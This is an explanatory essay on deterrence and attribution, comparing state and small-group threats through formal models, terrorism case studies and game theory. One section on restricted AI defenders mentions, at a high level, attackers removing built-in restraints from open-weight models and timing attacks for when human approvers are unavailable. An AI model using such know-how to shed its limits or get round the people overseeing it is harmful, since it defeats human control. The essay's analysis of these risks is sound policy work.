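# Deterrence and attribution: how AI threats from states differ from those of small groups

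## What deterrence requires and why the attacker's identity matters

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the potential attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Strategists worked out most of the theory during the Cold War with nuclear missiles in mind, and it suits them well. Satellites and radar detect a launch within minutes and show where it began, and only a handful of governments own such weapons, so the victim knows whom to strike in return. A computer intrusion, however, may arrive through hijacked machines in several countries, and the victim may not notice it for a year. A disease outbreak can be even harder to attribute, since doctors may not know at first whether anyone caused it on purpose.

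In *Defending a New Domain* (2010), William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote that "a missile comes with a return address, a computer virus generally does not." A return address here means an identifiable target for retaliation, such as territory, a government, forces or assets. Lynn had several reasons to doubt that Cold War retaliation would carry over to computer networks. Identifying an attacker may take months of forensic work, if it succeeds at all, and the culprit may turn out to be a terrorist group with no assets to hit. Attacks often come through co-opted servers in neutral countries, so a response could have unintended consequences. Many intrusions also resemble spying more than war. Lynn concluded that the United States would have to rely more on denying attackers any benefit than on punishing them. He was slightly more hopeful in 2011, when he unveiled the Pentagon's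 first cyberspace strategy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ambiguous Attacks*, he repeated the line about the return address but added that identifying attackers was getting much better, though it was still laborious.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that AI can speed up and multiply cyberattacks, and can do the same for cyber defence. A government facing a rival state may need quite different things from its AI defences than a government facing an anonymous group. How much those needs differ depends on how deterrence works.

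### Punishment, denial and credibility

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, distinguished two kinds of deterrence in his 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate after an attack, for example by bombing the attacker's bases. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that an attack will probably fail or gain little, for example by keeping networks well patched and stockpiling vaccines.

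When deterrence fails, good defences still limit the damage, but a threat of punishment can no longer prevent the attack, and carrying it out will not repair anything. Punishment also requires the defender to know who attacked, whereas a patched network keeps out intruders even if nobody ever identifies them.

The weak point of deterrence by punishment is credibility, meaning the attacker's belief that the defender would carry out the threatened response. Retaliation cannot undo an attack and may be expensive or dangerous, so an attacker may expect the defender to back down. Much of the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to found the field, concerns how a defender can commit itself in advance so that backing down becomes harder than following through.

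On Schelling's account, as Lonergan summarises it, deterrence requires more than a credible threat. The defender has to know what the adversary values, threaten it, and communicate the threat clearly. The defender also has to assure the adversary that restraint will avoid punishment, because an adversary that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

### When the threat of punishment is enough

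Let *G* be what an attacker expects to gain from an attack, after its own expenses and allowing for the chance of failure. Let *a* be the chance that the defender correctly attributes the attack, *w* the chance that the defender retaliates once it has identified the attacker, and *C* the cost that retaliation imposes. On average, attacking then brings a penalty of *a* × *w* × *C*, and punishment deters only if

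*G* < *a* × *w* × *C*

Researchers generally agree on the attribution part of this. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) starts from the observation that uncertain attribution lowers the expected penalty, because the penalty is multiplied by the probability of correct attribution. The factor *w* reflects the older concern about credibility.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker's gain is 10 and the penalty from retaliation is 100. If the attacker puts both chances at one half, the expected penalty is 25, which outweighs the gain. If the chance of attribution drops to one in ten, the expected penalty is only 5, and the attack becomes worthwhile. The defender could threaten a penalty above 200 to compensate, but a threat that large may be harder to believe, in which case *w* falls as *C* rises. Because the terms multiply, no threat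 is large enough to make up for a chance of zero, so retaliation cannot deter an attacker who is sure that nobody will trace the attack.

Anonymity lowers *a*, because the defender is less likely to identify the right culprit. A lack of assets lowers *C*, because the attacker has little to lose from retaliation. Readiness to die also lowers *C*, and the usual argument that threats cannot deter terrorists rests largely on it. Fear of escalation lowers *w*, because a defender that knows who attacked may still be unwilling to strike a nuclear-armed state. States can therefore be hard to deter too. A peer state, meaning a rival with comparable military and AI capabilities, has a great deal to lose, which makes *C* large, but it can also hit back, which may keep *w* small.

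In this simplified condition, each term is the attacker's own estimate, right or wrong. That is why officials advertise their ability to trace attacks. Baliga and colleagues quote a 2012 warning from Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense, that the country could locate aggressors and hold them accountable. If potential attackers believed him, the warning raised *a*.

The terms *a* and *w* are also not independent. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the defender suffers an extra loss for retaliating against the wrong party. A defender who is 60 percent sure of a suspect therefore has a reason to hold back even when the suspect is guilty, so poor evidence weakens deterrence by lowering both *a* and *w*.

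Deterrence also depends on reassuring the attacker that it will be spared if it holds back. Suppose it expects to suffer the same retaliation with probability *b* even if it does nothing, perhaps because the defender may blame it for someone else's attack. Restraint then protects it less, and the condition tightens to *G* < (*a* × *w* − *b*) × *C*. A defender that retaliates against the usual suspects after every incident can raise *b* as fast as it raises *w*.

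Denial works on the other side of the inequality. *G* is itself roughly *p* × *V* − *k*, where *p* is the attack's chance of success, *V* is what success would be worth and *k* is what the attempt costs. The defender needs

*p* × *V* − *k* < *a* × *w* × *C*

Deterrence can work by making punishment more likely or more severe, or by making attacks less likely to succeed or more expensive to attempt. When the expected penalty is zero, only the second approach remains, which is roughly what Lynn concluded in 2010.

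### What it means to know who did it

Attribution means establishing, with some degree of confidence, who carried out an attack and who ordered or sponsored it. Investigators have to identify the machine or material the attack came from, the people who used it, and who, if anyone, directed or sponsored those people. They can get one of these right and the others badly wrong.

In 1998, the US Department of Defense ran an investigation called Solar Sunrise into intruders who were taking sensitive data from military computers while the United States prepared for possible military action in Iraq. The traffic came from Abu Dhabi. Baliga and colleagues recount that investigators first blamed Iraq and that the government even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The investigators had located a real machine, but they had inferred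 who was using it and who sponsored them from the political situation.

The opposite error, blaming an individual for a state's attack, occurred after the theft of files from the Democratic National Committee's servers during the 2016 US election. Early accounts credited a lone Romanian hacker who used the name Guccifer 2.0, but American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented the persona to cover their tracks. A government that had believed the first story would have had almost nothing to retaliate against.

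Biological attacks raise the same difficulties, but the evidence is different. Sequencing a pathogen's genome may link it to a particular laboratory's stock, but it doesn't show who took the sample or whether they acted on orders.

How far an investigation has to go depends on how the defender wants to respond. A network operator can block a hostile server without knowing who rents it, but a prosecutor has to identify individuals. Retaliating against a government requires evidence that it sponsored the attack, and attackers have the most reason to hide the sponsor. A state can act through a proxy, which is a non-state group that it sponsors, directs or merely tolerates. It can also carry out a false flag operation, which is meant to make someone else appear responsible. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter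 Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, so that the most easily traced evidence pointed to the wrong country.

A defender may also know who attacked it without being able to show it. An intelligence agency may be certain of a culprit because it has an informant or has broken into the culprit's network, and it would lose that source by publishing the evidence. Lynn's article describes how malicious code on an infected flash drive spread through the networks of US Central Command in 2008, and it blames "a foreign intelligence agency" without naming the country or setting out the evidence. Private certainty may be enough for a quiet response or a warning delivered in person. A government that wants allies to join in sanctions, or its public to accept the risk of war, generally has to show more evidence. So *w* can be low even when the defender is sure who attacked it, because it cannot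 make its case publicly.

### Defenders that accept limits

A restricted AI defender is an AI system used for defence that operates under limits, such as human approval, shutdown and bans on some operations. Most published limits of this kind come from companies and cover general-purpose models. A recent example is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company published as a draft for public consultation on 14 September 2026.

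Microsoft's draft code takes precedence over the policies of businesses that deploy the models, and those policies take precedence over the wishes of individual users. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the clauses on human control. Models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide their action traces from human auditors. When working autonomously, they must stop at an agreed point unless they get new authorisation to continue. If a model can complete a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task.

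Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command*, reports that the draft also separates defensive cyber research from operational attack capability. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*, reports that its absolute prohibitions include cyberattacks and evading human control by deception or collusion. A defensive AI built to follow these rules could find and repair flaws in its own side's networks, but it presumably could not break into the attacker's servers to stop an attack at the source.

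The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other companies' models that it hosts, and it is not a military doctrine. Hennis notes that Microsoft was not yet training on it in September and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. But the draft illustrates a concrete problem, which is that the attacker's AI may have no such rules. A hostile government can train a model without them. A small group can take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how, and try to remove any restraints built into it. An attacker can also read a published code and plan around it, for instance by timing an attack for when the people who must approve a response are asleep.

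The most obvious handicap is speed, which worried planners well before modern AI. By 2010 the US military already ran defences that blocked intrusions automatically because, in Lynn's words, "milliseconds can make a difference." No human can approve each step at that pace. The Pentagon's answer was to settle the rules of engagement largely in advance, which Lynn admitted was exceedingly difficult. Advance approval lets a restricted system act fast, but only in situations somebody foresaw.

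The limits may also help deterrence. Lonergan argues that autonomy and speed can make a threat of punishment more credible, but can also undermine reassurance if a machine delivers the punishment too quickly for anyone to call it off. By the same reasoning, a rival can more easily trust a defender that humans can reliably stop. Such a defender is also less likely to be misled by planted evidence into hitting the wrong country.

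The second inequality shows that whether the handicap matters depends heavily on who is attacking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker and an attempt costs 5. A rival state puts the chance of attribution at 0.8, the chance of retaliation at 0.5 and the harm from retaliation at 300. Its expected penalty is 120, more than a successful attack is worth, so deterrence would hold even if the restricted AI lost every time. An anonymous group puts the chance of attribution at 0.1, the chance of retaliation at 0.5 and the harm at 20. Its expected penalty is 1, so attacking is worthwhile unless the defender stops more than 94 attempts in 100. If AI tools cut the cost of an attempt from 5 to 1, that threshold rises to 98.

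Deterring the rival state depends on the defender still being able to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. An intrusion that disabled the defender's command networks or revealed the positions of its missile submarines could bring the expected penalty close to zero, and the rival would then have as little to fear as the anonymous group.

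## Why small groups are thought undeterrable, and how far that is true

After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government came to believe that terrorists in general had as little to fear from retaliation as the anonymous group in that example. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point* (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2002), President George W. Bush told graduating cadets on 1 June that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend." He pointed out that the attacks had taken a few dozen men and a few hundred thousand dollars, less than the price of one tank. If such groups obtained chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, he argued, they could strike great nations, and a government that waited for the threat to develop fully would have waited too long.

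The view became official US policy in September 2002, in the National Security Strategy. Its fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, states that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy" whose soldiers seek martyrdom and whose best protection is statelessness. The administration reserved the right to strike first, even when it did not know where or when the enemy would attack.

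The doctrine was less absolute than its best-known lines. Bush told the cadets that deterrence still applied in some cases. The National Security Strategy describes the threat of retaliation as "less likely to work" against the leaders of rogue states, which is a weaker claim than the one it makes about terrorists. It also says that preparing for the effects of unconventional weapons would provide some deterrence by denial. In his introduction to the strategy, Bush promised to hold to account any nation that harboured terrorists, which assumes that the hosts, at least, have something to lose.

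Many commentators also doubted that the terrorists themselves could be deterred. Wilner (2008) collected examples in *Global Counterterrorism*. The journalist Fareed Zakaria asked how anyone could deter a person who was "willing, indeed eager, to die." The Chechen squad that seized a Moscow theatre in 2002 said its members wanted to die more than their hostages wanted to live.

### The three claims and the replies to them

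In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) divided the case against deterrence into three claims: terrorists are irrational and so do not respond to incentives, they value their goals above anything a state could threaten, and they have no known location to retaliate against. Trager and Zagorcheva thought each claim was either wrong or less damaging than it looked.

Irrationality is the easiest of the three to answer, because deterrence requires only that a group's leaders notice losses and adjust. A suicide bomber may not weigh his own future, but someone else usually chose the tactic and the target, and that person may calculate carefully. Using data from the political scientist Robert Pape, Trager and Zagorcheva count 41 suicide attacks in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 in 2000–03. Pape argues that groups adopted the tactic because it had proved effective at coercing democracies.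 Groups also trade with partners whose causes they don't share. In 2001 the Colombian authorities arrested three members of the Irish Republican Army on suspicion of teaching urban bombing to a Marxist guerrilla movement.

However, a calculating leadership may decide that retaliation would help it. Wilner raises the possibility that al-Qaeda wanted more Western military intervention to speed up political and religious upheaval. In that case the cost *C* in the earlier inequality is negative, and a defender that gets better at finding and striking the group makes attacks more attractive. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend retaliating narrowly. After Palestinian gunmen took Israeli athletes hostage at the 1972 Munich Olympics, Israel assassinated two of the three surviving attackers without significant harm to bystanders. Critics replied that the campaign had used up much manpower and money.

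The claim about motivation is harder to answer, and Trager and Zagorcheva call it the most serious difficulty. They define motivation as how much a group values its political goals relative to life, liberty, property and social standing. A state can frighten a weakly motivated group with prison, as it can most criminals. Prison won't frighten a strongly motivated group, but the group may still fear for its cause, which a state can often damage badly.

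A deterrent threat has to come with the reassurance that Schelling described, that the target will be spared if it complies. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore treat deterrence as a bargain, which is impossible between parties whose preferences are exactly opposed. They think few groups are that opposed to the United States. Of the 42 organisations on the State Department's terrorist list in 2005, the vast majority cared mostly about a local conflict in which Washington had little stake. The United States could therefore offer to stay out of a group's war as long as the group stayed away from al-Qaeda. Releasing captured militants would not work as an offer, because the state has to be able to withdraw what it gives.

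The bargain can also limit violence without ending it. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon, hoping to break Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. About 400,000 people fled north, and the shelling killed 102 civilians sheltering in a United Nations compound. Hezbollah kept firing rockets throughout. The escalation ended with an American-brokered agreement that Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel, and that Israel and its local allies would not attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah continued to fight Israeli forces in Lebanon. Trager and Zagorcheva judged in 2005 that both sides had generally respected the limits, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war the following summer.

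Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence fails against groups that are both highly motivated and wholly opposed to the defender, which in 2005 meant certain parts of al-Qaeda. They add that it may appear to succeed, because a group that expects effective retaliation has a reason to wait and prepare one large attack instead of several small ones, and the lack of attacks may make the defender complacent. Bush and his critics were closer on this than their language suggests, and disagreed mainly about how many groups resemble al-Qaeda.

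### Supporters and early stages

A large attack needs far more people than those who carry it out. Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of RAND, an American research organisation, included leaders, lieutenants, financiers, logisticians, foot soldiers, religious figures and sympathetic sections of the population. Many of these people have houses, businesses and bank accounts, and no wish to die. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend concentrating threats on them.

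Trager and Zagorcheva also recommend threatening people early in a plot. Before September 2001, Mohammed Atta and his associates spent years arranging money, visas, lodgings and flight lessons. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to a recruit. If he gives the plot one chance in ten at the outset, joining is worth only 10 to him. If the chance has risen to eight in ten by the last morning, going ahead is worth 80. An expected penalty of 15 would deter him at the start but not at the end. However, Trager and Zagorcheva admit that the early stages are often the hardest to detect.

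Financiers are also hard to find. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of its 2004 report, describes years of failure. The CIA set up its unit on Osama bin Laden in 1996, originally to work on terrorist finance, but two years later the agency could still only guess at the main sources of his budget. The Saudi government had held one of al-Qaeda's financial officials since 1997 but never let American investigators question him directly. Progress came only after the attacks of September 2001. The United States then shut down several important sources of funds, and in 2002 American investigators announced that they had traced tens of millions of dollars to al-Qaeda, mostly from Saudi sources. Trager and Zagorcheva would answer that pursuing the last attack's donors, even at great expense, serves to warn the next attack's donors. But the record of the 1990s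 would have given donors little reason to worry.

### What a missing address does and does not prevent

Trager and Zagorcheva dispute the claim that terrorists have no "return address" to retaliate against. They argue that many groups have known bases, as al-Qaeda did in Afghanistan before 2001, and that states have found members of dispersed groups when they made it a priority. A state can also set back a group's cause without finding its members, by arming the government the group is fighting, discouraging concessions to it, helping its rivals or blocking its fund-raising abroad. Highly motivated groups should mind this most, since the cause is what they value.

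These replies apply only when the defender knows which group it faces, even if it can't locate the members. A government can't threaten the political goals of an organisation it hasn't identified, or withdraw an offer from it. Trager and Zagorcheva wrote about movements that mostly wanted the world to know what they stood for. Having a public cause makes such a movement easier to deter than an attacker who conceals both name and purpose.

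The same gap affects their proposal for dealing with many groups at once. A state that threatens every group may not be believed, because it lacks the resources to pursue them all. The proposal is that it should instead threaten to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be a little less violent than the others, and none can trust the rest to coordinate. But each group also has a reason to hide its responsibility for its worst attacks, or to let a rival take the blame.

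### The Philippines

Trager and Zagorcheva's main evidence comes from the southern Philippines, where the American and Philippine governments threatened one Muslim armed group and attacked another.

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) broke away from an older separatist movement and fought for greater autonomy for the region's Muslims. It kept fighting after government forces overran its main base, Camp Abubakar, in July 2000. Western and Asian intelligence sources reported that the MILF had opened the camp to foreign jihadists at bin Laden's request. A bomb-maker from Jemaah Islamiah, an Indonesian-based group with ties to al-Qaeda, had also trained terrorists at an MILF camp.

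After September 2001 the American and Philippine governments threatened to put the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) on the American list of terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fund-raising abroad. The American ambassador, Francis Ricciardone, warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. Meanwhile the peace talks gave the MILF a chance of getting some of what it wanted. In November 2002 it promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later supplied intelligence and some operational support for strikes on kidnapping gangs in its own territory.

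This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most claims of successful deterrence, where the adversary may never have intended to act. The MILF had cooperated with these groups before, so it plausibly would have done so again, and the threats against it had grown sharply.

However, the MILF may have been drifting away from al-Qaeda anyway, since peace talks had begun before September 2001 and it had condemned the attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for holy war of its own accord. Philippine officials also changed their story about its foreign links as their political needs changed. The press reported Ricciardone's warning about the aid in October 2003, almost a year after the MILF's promise, which suggests that Washington did not think the links were broken.

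The Abu Sayyaf Group received different treatment. It had a few hundred members, old ties to bin Laden and, in the State Department's view, a primary interest in ransom money. From January to July 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers hunted it on the island of Basilan. They killed several hundred members and pacified the island, but only one of the three hostages they were meant to free came home. Most of the group's leaders survived and moved to another island, Jolo, where the group carried out more bombings, one of which killed an American soldier.

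Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that threats combined with an offer achieved more than force did. The comparison is suggestive, but the two groups differed in size, aims and willingness to negotiate, so the choice of method can't explain the whole difference in results. The two methods also overlapped. Trager and Zagorcheva themselves note that the campaign against Abu Sayyaf must have been at least an implicit threat to the MILF. The soldiers on Basilan probably made that threat more credible.

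Attacking several groups at once can also lead them to cooperate. When Western governments froze the foreign assets of the New People's Army, a communist insurgency in the Philippines, the group announced that it would join forces with the MILF.

### The Taliban had an address

If supporters who hold territory are easier to deter than the terrorists they support, the Taliban should have been easy to deter. They governed most of Afghanistan, and Osama bin Laden, whom they were sheltering, could be roughly located.

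The 9/11 Commission describes attempts to make the Taliban expel bin Laden. In April 1998 an American delegation asked them to do so, and they answered that they did not know where he was and that he was no threat to the United States. That summer the head of Saudi intelligence, Prince Turki bin Faisal, obtained a promise of expulsion, apparently by using both incentives and threats. On 7 August al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Attribution was no obstacle, because American agencies had been monitoring an al-Qaeda cell in Nairobi for a year and soon established who was responsible. On 20 August the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan, killing 20 to 30 people and probably missing bin Laden by a few hours. It also formally warned the Taliban that it would hold them directly responsible for any further attacks on Americans by bin Laden's network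 while they sheltered him.

For a few days this seemed to work. Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, complained that the strikes were counterproductive but said he was open to talks about bin Laden. Taliban delegates asked what would happen to bin Laden if he went to Saudi Arabia. In September, Omar flatly refused Turki. Saudi Arabia, one of only three governments that recognised the Taliban, suspended relations, but Omar still did not give way.

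So the chance of attribution, *a*, was close to one here, and the host's location was well known. The problem was with the other terms. The American threat was not very believable. Trager and Zagorcheva cite a count of 2,400 anti-American terrorist incidents between 1983 and 1998, and the United States responded with military force to three of them. Many were presumably too minor to justify a military response, but a host deciding how seriously to take a warning would have noticed the pattern. Within the Clinton administration, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wanted a continuing campaign of strikes. Defence Secretary William Cohen thought the camps too primitive to be worth expensive missiles, and Clinton worried that near misses would win bin Laden recruits.

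The Taliban also had reasons not to expel bin Laden. He was spending large sums to help them, and they said their culture forbade them to turn out someone who had sought sanctuary. Their main patron was Pakistan's military intelligence service, and American officials hesitated to put more pressure on Pakistan. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, feared that further sanctions would bankrupt a nuclear-armed country and bring "total chaos".

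One intelligence report suggests that Omar did weigh consequences. According to the report, bin Laden said that Omar had left him free to act in any country, but had asked him not to claim responsibility for attacks in Pakistan or Saudi Arabia. If the report was accurate, Omar cared how two governments he depended on would react, and hoped that anonymity would prevent that reaction. He seems to have made no such request about the United States. This suggests that he could be deterred, but did not find the American threat frightening enough. It is only one report, though, and Omar had defied the Saudis in person.

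American forces overthrew the Taliban in 2001, so the threat of retaliation was real. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that powerful states can probably always deter hosts from supporting the largest attacks, because the response will match the scale of the attack. The response in 2001 did match the attack, but the prospect of it had not deterred the Taliban. A host may not know what the group it shelters is planning, and then it can't adjust its support to the scale of the retaliation that would follow.

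Other governments could also reasonably have concluded from Sudan's experience that parting with a terrorist would not protect them from attack. Sudan sheltered bin Laden until May 1996, when he left for Afghanistan after Sudanese officials, encouraged by the United States, had discussed expelling him. In August 1998 the United States nevertheless destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, which the CIA believed was making a nerve-gas ingredient with bin Laden's backing. The 9/11 Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate that belief.

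### Deterrence or disruption

Sceptics object more fundamentally to the claimed successes, arguing that much of what is called deterring terrorists consists of killing them, arresting them or blocking their access to targets. Wilner, who believes that terrorists can be deterred, sets out the difficulty fairly. After September 2001, airports made it almost impossible to carry a box cutter onto a plane. In December 2001 a man tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe, and in 2006 British-based plotters planned to use liquid explosives. Better screening may have influenced only the attackers' choice of weapon.

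Wilner also points out that because the United States had vowed to crush al-Qaeda, the group's leaders could hardly believe an offer to stop hunting them if they stopped attacking. The chance *b* of being punished anyway had therefore risen to about the level of *a* × *w*, and no penalty could deter them. A government will struggle to destroy a group and deter it at the same time.

*Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) reviews two decades of research that tried to widen the concept of deterrence. In indirect deterrence, a state threatens a third party that has influence over the group, as when the United States tells Iran that it will be held responsible for Hezbollah's attacks. Wilner's later work added deterrence by delegitimisation, in which a state undermines a group's religious or political justification for violence, so that the group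 loses the support of its own public if it attacks. Other researchers, drawing largely on Israel's experience, have proposed cumulative deterrence, in which a group learns from repeated defeats over many years that violence doesn't work.

Sin acknowledges that critics consider deterrence the wrong framework for small groups, and replies that existing research refutes them. But his own distinctions concede much to the critics. He writes that defeating a group is different from deterring it. If a drone kills a bomb-maker and the group switches to guns, the defender has changed the group's methods. If a drone kills a hard-line leader and the survivors start to consider politics, the defender may have changed the group's strategy. The two strikes would look the same to an onlooker. These examples are hypothetical, and Sin gives no count of how often the second outcome happens.

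He does cite a 2023 paper by Wolfowicz, Campedelli, Seaward and Gill, who concluded that more arrests and convictions deter terrorism but longer sentences do not. That suggests a defender gains more by raising the chance of identification than by raising the penalty. However, arrests also prevent dangerous people from carrying out attacks themselves, so a fall in attacks doesn't by itself prove that others were deterred.

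A workable test of deterrence is whether someone who could still act chose not to because of what would follow. The MILF mostly passes, since it kept its army and changed its alliances. The Abu Sayyaf members who died on Basilan do not, because they could no longer act. Investigators who close a donor's bank account disrupt him, but they deter someone only if other donors stop giving as a result. Disruption requires the defender to find each new group in time, whereas a credible threat can also restrain people the defender has never heard of.

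### Movements, criminals, sects and lone attackers

The term "small actor" covers people with very little in common. Territorial movements such as the MILF and Hezbollah, which are small only compared with the states they fight, are the most deterrable. This is because they have land, constituents and a political future to lose, and because they usually want something that a distant power could help or hinder.

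Criminals who want money ought to be deterrable too, because they value their lives, freedom and property. The risk of arrest keeps many people from stealing, even though the police don't catch every thief. Abu Sayyaf doesn't fit this pattern well, since it apparently existed to collect ransoms but kept going after losing hundreds of members. Perhaps its leaders believed that the two governments would hunt them whatever they did. For other criminals, deterrence more often depends on whether the police can find them and whether the country they live in will hand them over.

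Apocalyptic sects are the kind of attacker Bush described. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian pointed out that even the Islamic State has constituents it would not want a biological weapon to kill. A sect that wants mass death for its own sake has no such restraint. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought biological weapons and released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, had many scientists and engineers. Byman and Subrahmanian put nihilistic individuals, who hate society and want it to collapse, in the same category. Denial is nearly the only option against such people, although threats may still deter their landlords, suppliers and less committed recruits.

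Lone attackers vary more. Some want to live and would fear arrest, but others expect to die and have no organisation whose future anyone could threaten. They also need hardly any of the financiers, recruiters and hosts on whom Trager and Zagorcheva's strategy depends.

AI may make small groups harder to deter by reducing the number of helpers they need. Byman and Subrahmanian expect it to let individuals and small groups do things that used to take more people, money and expertise. Each helper a plot no longer needs is one fewer person with a bank account to freeze or a reason to inform. If AI makes a group of three as capable as a group of thirty, the defender loses most of the people it had some chance of deterring. The effect would be greatest for attacks carried out entirely on computers, because a group planning a bombing still has to buy materials and find somewhere to work.

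### Why terrorists are slow to adopt AI

AI has so far made only a modest difference to terrorist groups. Byman and Subrahmanian describe these groups as conservative about technology. Guns and a few kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks over the past decade because they are cheap and effective. Groups have used AI mainly for propaganda. Byman and Subrahmanian expect it to help them most with recruitment, fraud and planning, and to make them more competent gradually.

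Most of the reasons the CSIS brief gives for this caution are practical. A new kind of bomb may fail to explode, experiments use up scarce money, and few members are trained scientists. The brief does include retaliation among the consequences of an operational mistake, alongside exposed networks, lost safe havens and alienated supporters. But Byman and Subrahmanian do not describe any group that gave up an AI tool because it feared government retaliation.

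Fear of retaliation would be an odd reason for a group to avoid AI in particular. Governments retaliate for the damage an attack does, so planning the same bombing with a chatbot's help would not obviously make the response worse. Fear of detection is a more plausible reason, since long experiments give intelligence agencies more chances to notice the group. Running an open-weight model on its own computer reduces that risk, at least for the work done on a computer.

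State sponsors are the clearest exception. Byman and Subrahmanian think that governments such as Iran's prefer deniable, limited operations to avoid direct confrontation with stronger enemies, and that they may hesitate to give a proxy advanced AI that it could use in unintended ways. Their caution depends on being a known target for retaliation, and it should last as long as the threat of retaliation stays credible. A small group's caution depends largely on AI tools being unreliable and hard to use, and both problems are shrinking.

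## How uncertain attribution changes deterrence in formal models

A small group that threats cannot deter may also make rival states harder to deter. If an attack could have come from either, the defender is less sure that the state is guilty and less willing to punish it. The earlier inequalities leave out this effect because they treat the chance of attribution as a fixed number for each attacker, when it depends partly on what other actors are doing.

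Baliga and colleagues built their 2020 model around this dependence. The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers, which could be governments or independent hackers.

### One defender and several suspects

The game has two stages. In the first, either one attacker or none is randomly given an opportunity to attack. An attacker with an opportunity decides whether to attack, knowing what an attack would be worth to it. The defender doesn't know this value. In the second, the defender sees some evidence, which game theorists call a signal, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. The signal covers everything the defender can learn about a possible attack, such as which systems it hit, where the servers were and how the attacker wrote the code.

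The evidence can mislead the defender in three ways. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack that didn't happen. The same three researchers suggest in The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that a worm found in American military networks in 2008 may have been a false alarm, since it was crude enough to have got there without hostile intent. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did when its engineers blamed faulty parts for the damage the Stuxnet worm was doing to centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear plant. In a misidentification, the defender notices the attack but blames the wrong party, as American investigators did in Solar Sunrise.

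A careful defender weighs the evidence together with what it knows about each suspect's habits. Let *q*ᵢ be the overall chance that suspect *i* attacks, and *q*₀ the chance that nobody does. Let *π*ᵢ be the chance that an attack by *i* would produce the evidence in front of the defender, and *π*₀ the chance that the same evidence would turn up without any attack. The probability that suspect *i* is guilty is then

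*β*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ*π*ᵢ / (*q*₀*π*₀ + *q*₁*π*₁ + … + *q*ₙ*π*ₙ)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The denominator adds up the probabilities of all the ways the evidence could have arisen, and the numerator is the probability of the one in which *i* did it.

Punishing a suspect brings the defender a benefit *y*, from which it must subtract 1 if the suspect is innocent. It therefore retaliates when

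*y* > 1 − *β*ᵢ

or in words, when the benefit exceeds the chance that the suspect is innocent. A defender with a *y* of 0.5 needs to be at least 50 percent sure, and one with a *y* of 0.1 needs to be 90 percent sure.

Each attacker compares its gain with how much attacking raises its risk of retaliation. The risk it would face even without attacking cancels out, as the chance *b* did earlier.

### How one aggressive attacker emboldens the others

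Suppose two suspects, A and B, have equally many opportunities to attack, and there are no false alarms. When either one attacks, the evidence points to the real culprit 70 percent of the time and to the other suspect 30 percent of the time. If both use 20 percent of their opportunities, there is a 70 percent chance that B is guilty when the evidence points to B. A defender that needs 50 percent confidence will then punish B.

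Now suppose A triples its attack rate to 60 percent of its opportunities. The evidence is as good as before and B's behaviour hasn't changed, but many more of the attacks that seem to come from B are really A's. When the evidence points to B, the probability that B is guilty falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.44, so the defender doesn't punish B. When B attacks and the evidence points to A, the defender punishes A. B's risk of retaliation after an attack therefore falls from 70 percent to zero.

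B can now attack more often, using nearly 26 percent of its opportunities before evidence pointing to it again implies a 50 percent probability that it is guilty. B's extra attacks also help A slightly. When evidence points to A, the probability that A is guilty is now about 84 percent, down from 87.5 percent, so a defender that required 85 percent confidence before punishing anyone would not punish A either.

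Economists call this relationship strategic complementarity, meaning that when one party does more of something, the others have a reason to do more of it too. The attackers in the model don't communicate with each other. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky says that if the United States blamed Russia and China for every cyberattack, for example, North Korea and Iran would be free to attack.

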